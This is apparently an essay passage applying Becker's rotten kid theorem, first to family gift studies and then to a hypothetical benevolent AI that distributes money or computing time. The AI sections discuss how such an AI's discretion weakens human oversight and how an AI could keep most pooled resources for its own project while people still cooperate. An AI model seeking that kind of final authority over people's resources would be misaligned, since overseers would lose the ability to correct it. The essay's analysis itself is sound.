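These studies measure what parents do, not the kids' response that Becker's theorem predicts. But the kids have a reason to behave only because parents adjust their gifts, so the estimates also give an idea of how strong that reason is.

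Suppose a kid can gain $50 by an action that costs his parent $100. If she always adjusts her gift so that he ends up with 5 cents of every dollar of family income, the action will leave him $2.50 worse off, because family income falls by $50. He therefore won't take it. If her gift instead responds as Altonji and colleagues estimate, it falls by $4 because he is richer and by $5 because she is poorer, so he ends up $41 better off.

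With responses of this size, a selfish kid would refrain from gaining at the parent's expense only if the parent lost more than 18 times what he gained. This calculation counts only the current gift, but even if later gifts and bequests doubled the parent's response to her own losses, the threshold would still be nine times his gain. Most grown children don't take from their parents on these terms, so something other than the prospect of a smaller gift must restrain them. The obvious candidate is affection, which the theorem's selfish kid lacks.

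### Families in the laboratory

Surveys don't show whether a selfish family member maximizes family income, because nobody records the opportunities he turned down. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the opportunities themselves, usually through a public good game. Each player divides some money between a private account and a group account. The researchers increase the money in the group account and split it equally among the players, regardless of who contributed it.

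In *Intergenerational cooperation within the household*, Molina, Ferrer and colleagues used groups of three. In each round, each player received 10 units to keep or contribute to a group account, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. A player who contributed a unit therefore got back half of it, while the group as a whole gained half a unit. Each player ended up with 10 units if all three kept everything and 15 if all three contributed everything.

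A selfish player without a household head should contribute nothing. But if one of the other players is a parent who will divide the family's winnings equally at home, each unit a kid contributes raises his final share by a sixth of a unit, so a rotten kid should contribute all 10 units.

Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, used a game of this kind to test the theorem on parents and children, who played both with their own family and with strangers. Both generations contributed more when they played with their family. Becker's theorem predicts that the children will contribute enough to maximize the family's income, but they contributed less than that. *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that the children gave less than the parents and that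 their contributions generally declined as they repeated the game.

This is direct evidence against the theorem as a description of how children behave, but it doesn't show which step of the argument failed. The children may not have thought far enough ahead. They may also have expected their parents to let them keep whatever they won, which seems reasonable given the sums at stake in an experiment. In that case, keeping the money was the selfish choice, and the family lacked a head who adjusts her gifts. The larger contributions within families don't prove that the children expected an adjustment either, because children who care about their parents would also contribute more.

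Molina and colleagues recruited 55 families in Zaragoza, Spain, each with a young person aged 17 to 19, a parent and a grandparent. Everyone played ten rounds with their own relatives, ten with strangers from the same three generations, and ten in groups formed at random. Some families started together and others started in the random groups, so the researchers could check whether the order mattered.

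All three generations contributed more when they played with relatives, and the difference was largest for the young. Over the whole experiment, young people contributed an average of 5.05 units, parents 6.21 and grandparents 5.95. This gap appeared mainly among strangers, since the three generations contributed similar amounts when they played with relatives.

These results fit the idea that teenagers cooperate at home even if they are less generous elsewhere. But the game had no stage in which a parent could redistribute the winnings, so it did not test the theorem. Participants typically earned between 8 and 12 euros, including 5 euros for turning up, which left little for a parent to redistribute later.

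Experiments with couples also give mixed results. Molina and colleagues describe one by Cochard, Couprie and Hopfensitz, in which partners were more likely to let each other down if they were married, had children or did not care about their joint income. In another, Beblo and Beninger found that German couples were more likely to pool their incomes if they had similar social and economic backgrounds. Becker's pooling requires one partner to give money to the other, whether or not they are similar, and such giving is more likely when their incomes are far apart.

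Da Silva's study of the reading light, which he calls an "online in silico experiment", combined a computer simulation with online AI tools, and the husband and wife were hypothetical. The results follow from the biases he built into the model, so they show what such biases could do but not how common they are in real marriages.

### Gifts and hours of work

The lazy kid worked less because his parent's gift made up for part of what he failed to earn. In *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Sescon looked for this pattern in the Philippines, where many households receive money from relatives abroad. He combined two national surveys from 2003, with data on 40,551 workers, and estimated how weekly hours of work per person varied with the share of household income from gifts and remittances, controlling for income per head and the kinds of jobs family members held.

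Sescon divided the workers into four groups by how long they worked. Among those who worked less than 24 hours a week, a gift share 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 22 minutes less work. The difference was 16 minutes for those who worked 24 to 40 hours and 4 minutes for those who worked between 40 and 56. Among people who worked 56 hours or more, a larger gift share was associated with about 30 minutes more work. Sescon calls this last group "altruist" workers, who work long hours for the sake of others, and he interprets the results for the other three groups as evidence of the Samaritan's dilemma.

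The pattern is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. Sescon acknowledges that causation could run either way, since some people may receive more because they work less. A caring relative would be expected to give more to someone who works less, even if that person simply can't find work. The study also measures gifts as a share of household income, which rises when earnings fall even if the gifts haven't changed. Splitting the sample by hours of work, the outcome being studied, can also distort the estimates within each group. Finally, the data leave out family members without a job, who may be the most affected by expected help.

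Sescon's theory usefully distinguishes gifts that replace work from gifts that make it more productive. A farming family that receives more food than it needs may cut its working day from four hours to two. If it has unused land and receives a tractor and some training, it may increase its day to eight. But the survey doesn't separate the two kinds of gift, and it records mostly consumption goods and cash.

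Assigning payments at random would solve the problem of cause and effect. Researchers have done this in trials of guaranteed incomes, which pay people a fixed sum whatever they earn. These trials can test whether people work less when they are richer, but not whether they work less to look needy, because looking needy wouldn't increase the payment.

The kid with 100 hours worked 33.3 hours less when his parent gave after seeing his earnings than he would have without a gift. He cut 11.1 of those hours because he was richer and 22.2 because he had an incentive to look needy. A guaranteed-income trial would measure only the 11.1-hour reduction.

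The second effect is large here because the parent cuts her gift by 50 cents for each dollar he earns. If she cut it by only 8 cents, as in the estimates of Altonji and colleagues, and he still ended up with a gift of 33.3, he would work 53.1 hours, only 2.5 fewer than with the fixed gift. If those estimates are about right, most American parents reduce their gifts so little as their grown children earn more that they run little risk of making them idle in this way, and have little power to make selfish ones behave. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to compare people whose help shrinks as they earn more with people who receive the same amount of help whatever they earn.

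## A benevolent AI in the role of the household head

Most American parents seem to adjust their gifts too little to influence selfish grown children. A head who adjusted her gifts fully would have much more influence. An AI system might one day be such a head, if it cared about people and controlled something they wanted, such as money, computing time or its own help.

Researchers on AI do not seem to have applied Becker's theorem to this case, so one has to infer most of the argument from the economics. Some proposals, however, start from a premise close to Becker's. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a motive of "kindness", defined as maximizing the total present and future reward of every individual the system knows of. A person's reward corresponds to utility here, so a kind AI would defer to people's own tastes,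 as Becker's altruist does.

A benevolent AI might be able to get selfish people to cooperate without threatening anyone. Suppose it pays an income to everyone in a town of 1,000 people and sets the payments so that everyone ends up equally well off. If a shop owner gave up $1,000 to bring his neighbors a total of $3,000, the AI would replace his $1,000 and give him an equal share of the remaining $2,000, leaving him $2 better off. He would need no contract, and the AI would not have to find out what he had done.

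The AI's kindness would guarantee him the $2 only if the AI also believed that people benefit less from each extra dollar the more they have. Otherwise, it would have no reason to share the gain with him.

### Becker's conditions for an AI

The shop owner's $2 would shrink to a fifth of a cent in a city of a million. That would still be enough to make him act as the theorem predicts if he cared only about money. But if the sacrifice also took him ten minutes that the AI didn't notice, he would not bother.

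The AI must also give everyone whose behavior matters more than they could gain by misbehaving. Suppose it pays each person $10,000 a year, and a factory owner can make $1 million by polluting a river at a cost of $5 million to other people. Even if the AI stopped paying him, he would be $990,000 ahead that year. Rich people can often do the most harm, and they would have the least to fear from losing a gift. An AI that could also tax them would have more influence, but letting an AI tax people is a much bigger step than letting it give them money.

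Even the factory owner might find the AI's own help harder to give up than its money, unless he could get equally good help from another company's system. Pollak notes that a social choice theorist would call an altruist merely a "quasi-dictator" if his family can leave. Competition between AI systems would protect people from a head with bad values by letting them leave, but they could also leave one with good values.

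Whether the AI can decide last depends on what it gives. It can adjust a monthly payment after seeing how people behave, but it can't take back advice or a skill it has taught. Those gifts would put it in King Lear's position. But monthly payments bring back the problem of the kid who spends everything early.

People may also be able to change how much they benefit from a given amount of the AI's help. An AI tutor might give its time to whichever students would gain most from another hour. If falling behind made each hour of tutoring more useful to a student, the tutor would be rewarding him for skipping his homework, as in the case of the lazy rotten kid. The tutor would do better to fix the student's hours in advance.

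An AI might see effort and need better than a parent can, because it could go through far more records, but it would still have to estimate much of what it needed to know. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness* acknowledges that a kind AI can't have perfect information about people's circumstances or about what they find rewarding. Closer monitoring would help, but much of the scheme's appeal was that it was supposed to work without policing anyone.

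The people have to foresee how the AI will respond, but *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the utility functions of current AI systems are opaque even to their developers.

### Helping everyone or only those who cooperate

The closest research, *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), compares two simpler kinds of helpful AI in a simulated population of humans and AI agents who meet in pairs. Each can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by *c* and raises the other's by *b*, or defect, which changes neither payoff. A "Samaritan" AI always cooperates, while a "Discriminatory" AI cooperates only with people who cooperate themselves.

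If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, a person who cooperates gets 2 from either kind of AI. A person who defects gets 3 from the Samaritan and nothing from the Discriminatory AI. A selfish person who thought ahead would therefore cooperate only with the Discriminatory AI.

Yet Booker and colleagues found that the Samaritan AI sometimes led to more cooperation among the humans. The humans in their model don't think ahead. They copy others, and are more likely to copy someone who is doing better. The Samaritan AI led to more cooperation when success had little effect on whom they copied, because it always cooperated and so gave them an example to copy, while the Discriminatory AI did better when success had a stronger effect.

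Becker's kids would not be moved by a good example, so the Samaritan would lose its advantage in dealing with them. The Discriminatory AI is also quite unlike Becker's head, because it responds to what each person does, while the head responds only to how everyone ends up. In the main model, the AI reads each person's intentions without error.

Becker's head differs in the same way from the AI systems that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in a 2024 essay. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He added that this could be based on human values. Such an AI would have to judge people's conduct. It could reward people whose good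 deeds are too small to show up in their neighbors' incomes, but it would need to know much more about them.

### Dividing a computing budget

Suppose a university lets an AI system divide 120 units of computing time among three research teams. The teams need 10, 20 and 30 units for upkeep before they can do any research, which leaves 60 units for research. The AI wants each team to have the same amount for research, so it gives them 30, 40 and 50 units, leaving each with 20 after upkeep.

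Team 1 can save computing time in two ways. It can spend 3 units repairing a tool that Team 3 uses, which would cut Team 3's upkeep by 12. It can also spend a weekend rewriting its own software, which would cut its own upkeep by 9 but would be as bad for the team as losing 5 units.

If the AI divides the time afterwards and can see everyone's upkeep, Team 1 will repair the tool. Total upkeep falls by 9 units, so each team has 23 units for research instead of 20. Rewriting the software would also raise each team's research time to 23, but Team 1 would lose its weekend for a gain of 3 units, so it refuses. It would agree if the AI could see the work and counted it as a loss of 5 units. The AI would then give Team 1 enough extra time to leave every team about 1.3 units better off.

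Suppose the AI can't see how much upkeep each team needs and has to rely on what the teams report. If Team 1 claims to need 25 units for upkeep instead of 10, the AI gives it 40 units instead of 30, and the other teams lose 5 each. If every team exaggerates by 15, the exaggerations cancel out and the AI gives 30, 40 and 50 as before. But a team that stopped exaggerating on its own would lose units. If Team 1 alone went back to telling the truth, it would have only 10 units for research instead of 20.

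Relying on reports also removes the reason to repair the tool, even if Team 1 is honest. Team 3 can still report an upkeep of 30 after the repair and keep the 12 units it saves. Team 1 would report its 3 units of extra upkeep, get 2 of them back, and end up with 19 for research. But Team 1 would be willing to rewrite its own software, because it could hide the saving.

The university could instead have the AI announce fixed shares of 30, 40 and 50 at the start of the year. The table treats each opportunity separately and shows what Team 1 would do under each arrangement.

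| | Repairs Team 3's tool? | Rewrites its own software? | Exaggerates its upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides last and sees upkeep and effort | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI decides last and sees only upkeep | Yes | No | No |
| AI decides last and relies on reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shares fixed in advance | No | Yes | No |

Under fixed shares, Team 1 gains nothing by exaggerating, as long as the AI based the shares on figures the teams could not influence. Team 1 also keeps everything it saves on its own upkeep. But it has no reason to help Team 3, because the repair would use 3 of Team 1's units and bring it nothing in return.

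The AI could add a rule that moves 5 units from Team 3 to Team 1 if Team 1 repairs the tool. Team 1 would gain 2 and Team 3 would gain 7. But to write that rule, the AI or the university has to know about the tool beforehand. An AI that decides last and sees upkeep doesn't need to know, because the teams look for ways to help one another on their own. Losing this search is the main disadvantage of a fixed rule, and it matters most where useful opportunities are hard to list.

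An AI might be better than a parent at keeping to a fixed rule. Its developers could publish the rule and build the system to apply it without exceptions, even to a team that had used up its time by June and had a sympathetic reason. But that team could ask the university to overrule the AI. If the university usually gives in, teams will plan on it, and the rule will do little good.

### Discretion and human oversight

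An AI that decides last needs discretion, so its supervisor can't check its decisions against a fixed rule. The supervisor must instead assess whether the AI has judged everyone's needs well, which is much harder.

If the supervisor keeps the power to change the AI's decisions, the AI no longer has the last word. People will try to please or mislead the supervisor instead, and how well they behave will depend on what she cares about. The AI will keep most of its influence if she steps in rarely and only to correct clear mistakes, but if she redoes every division, she becomes the household head and the AI only advises her.

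AI companies currently say they want to keep people in charge. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI says that its models should use good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also tells models to support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down.

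A head who decides how much each person needs comes close to what the Spec warns against, even if she defers to their tastes in how they spend the money. OpenAI says the model should help people think their choices through and not treat its own prediction as their decision. That is sensible for an assistant with one user. But an AI that divides a budget among several people by asking each what they need again relies on their reports, which they have a reason to exaggerate.

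A public dispute arose in November 2026 over how much discretion to allow AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should hand some authority to superintelligent systems, and that executives elsewhere were objecting. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

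Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a particular task. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called gradually handing over control to AI a "terrible idea".

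Under Amodei's distinction, an AI that divides a university's computing time is performing a task, because the university chose the budget and can take the job away. An AI that set the incomes of a whole country after seeing how everyone had behaved would be governing it, even if it never gave anyone an order. Becker's argument works the same way in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

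### Whose preferences the outcome serves

When the theorem holds, the outcome is the head's first best, which depends on her values. Suppose an AI pools its resources with those of the people it supports, spends 90 percent of the total on its own project, and divides the rest equally among those people. If Becker's conditions hold, selfish people will maximize the total, just as they would if the AI kept nothing. Their cooperation would therefore not be evidence that the AI had good values.

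This seems a more serious problem for an AI than for a parent. Parents' concern for their children is common and fairly well understood, and a bad parent affects only one family. Developers would have to train an AI to care about people, and a mistake in that training could affect everyone who depended on the AI.

People might resist an AI whose division they thought unfair. Pollak notes that in experiments with take-it-or-leave-it offers, people often reject ungenerous ones even though they lose money by refusing. Such people are not purely selfish in the theorem's sense. They would limit what a stingy AI could keep for itself, but they might also refuse to cooperate with a generous one if they disagreed with it about what was fair.

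OpenAI objects to concentrated power more generally, saying in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want the benefits or the control of AI to be "concentrated in the hands of a few". A generous head could spread the benefits widely, but in Becker's argument she still makes the final decision about everyone's share.

### How present assistants differ

Present AI assistants are not in the head's position, because they mostly work with money, accounts and permissions that belong to somebody else. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are agents that run continuously and can work in a person's apps. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user gives them goals and defines what they may do on their own. More generally, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries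 for its models, developers direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits both have set.

An assistant like this is more like an employee than a rich parent. It may refuse to help a user gain $50 by costing a stranger $100, but it doesn't take $60 from the user afterwards and pay the stranger $90. The company that runs it is more like the head, because it decides how much computing time each customer gets. But it mostly sells that time, and paying customers have no reason to care about the company's total income.

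The Samaritan's dilemma doesn't fit present assistants well either. People may practice a skill less when an assistant can do the work for them, but they usually don't get more help by being worse at it. In that respect, the assistant's help is like a fixed gift. The dilemma would arise if a company gave extra free use to whoever seemed to be struggling most.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject* describes AI built to serve human goals as prosocial in one direction only, with no mechanism for dealing with humans who "defect". People, however, can stop using AI systems that defect or shut them down. People also hold most of the resources at present, so they are closer than AI to being the household head.

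*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this reverse arrangement. AI systems in the model sometimes suffer shocks, and people can restore the ones that have benefited them. The systems don't have to reason about human welfare, because the ones people restore are the ones that survive and spread. Behavior that benefits people can therefore spread even though it has direct disadvantages for the systems.

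This protection has two conditions. People must be able to tell accurately enough which systems have helped them, since below a minimum accuracy, selection favors no alignment. The systems must also depend on people to restore them. If they could recover from shocks on their own, people would be like a parent whose kid has become too rich to need her money.
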